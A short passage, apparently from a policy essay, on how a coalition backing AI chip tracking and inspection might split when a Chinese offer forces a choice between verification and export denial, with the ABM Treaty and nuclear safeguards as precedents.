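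Each group in a temporary coalition would leave once its own aims were met or became hopeless. If Congress passed the pending chip bills, advocates of a national lead might lose interest in further tracking. If Chinese factories caught up with Nvidia, those advocates might give up on denying China chips just as advocates of a halt needed more inspectors. A Chinese offer to trade inspections for chips would be most revealing, because supporters would have to choose between verification and denial.

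How the coalition responds to such a choice would be stronger evidence than whether it survives. The ABM Treaty lasted three decades and nuclear safeguards have lasted more than five, even though their supporters wanted different things throughout.
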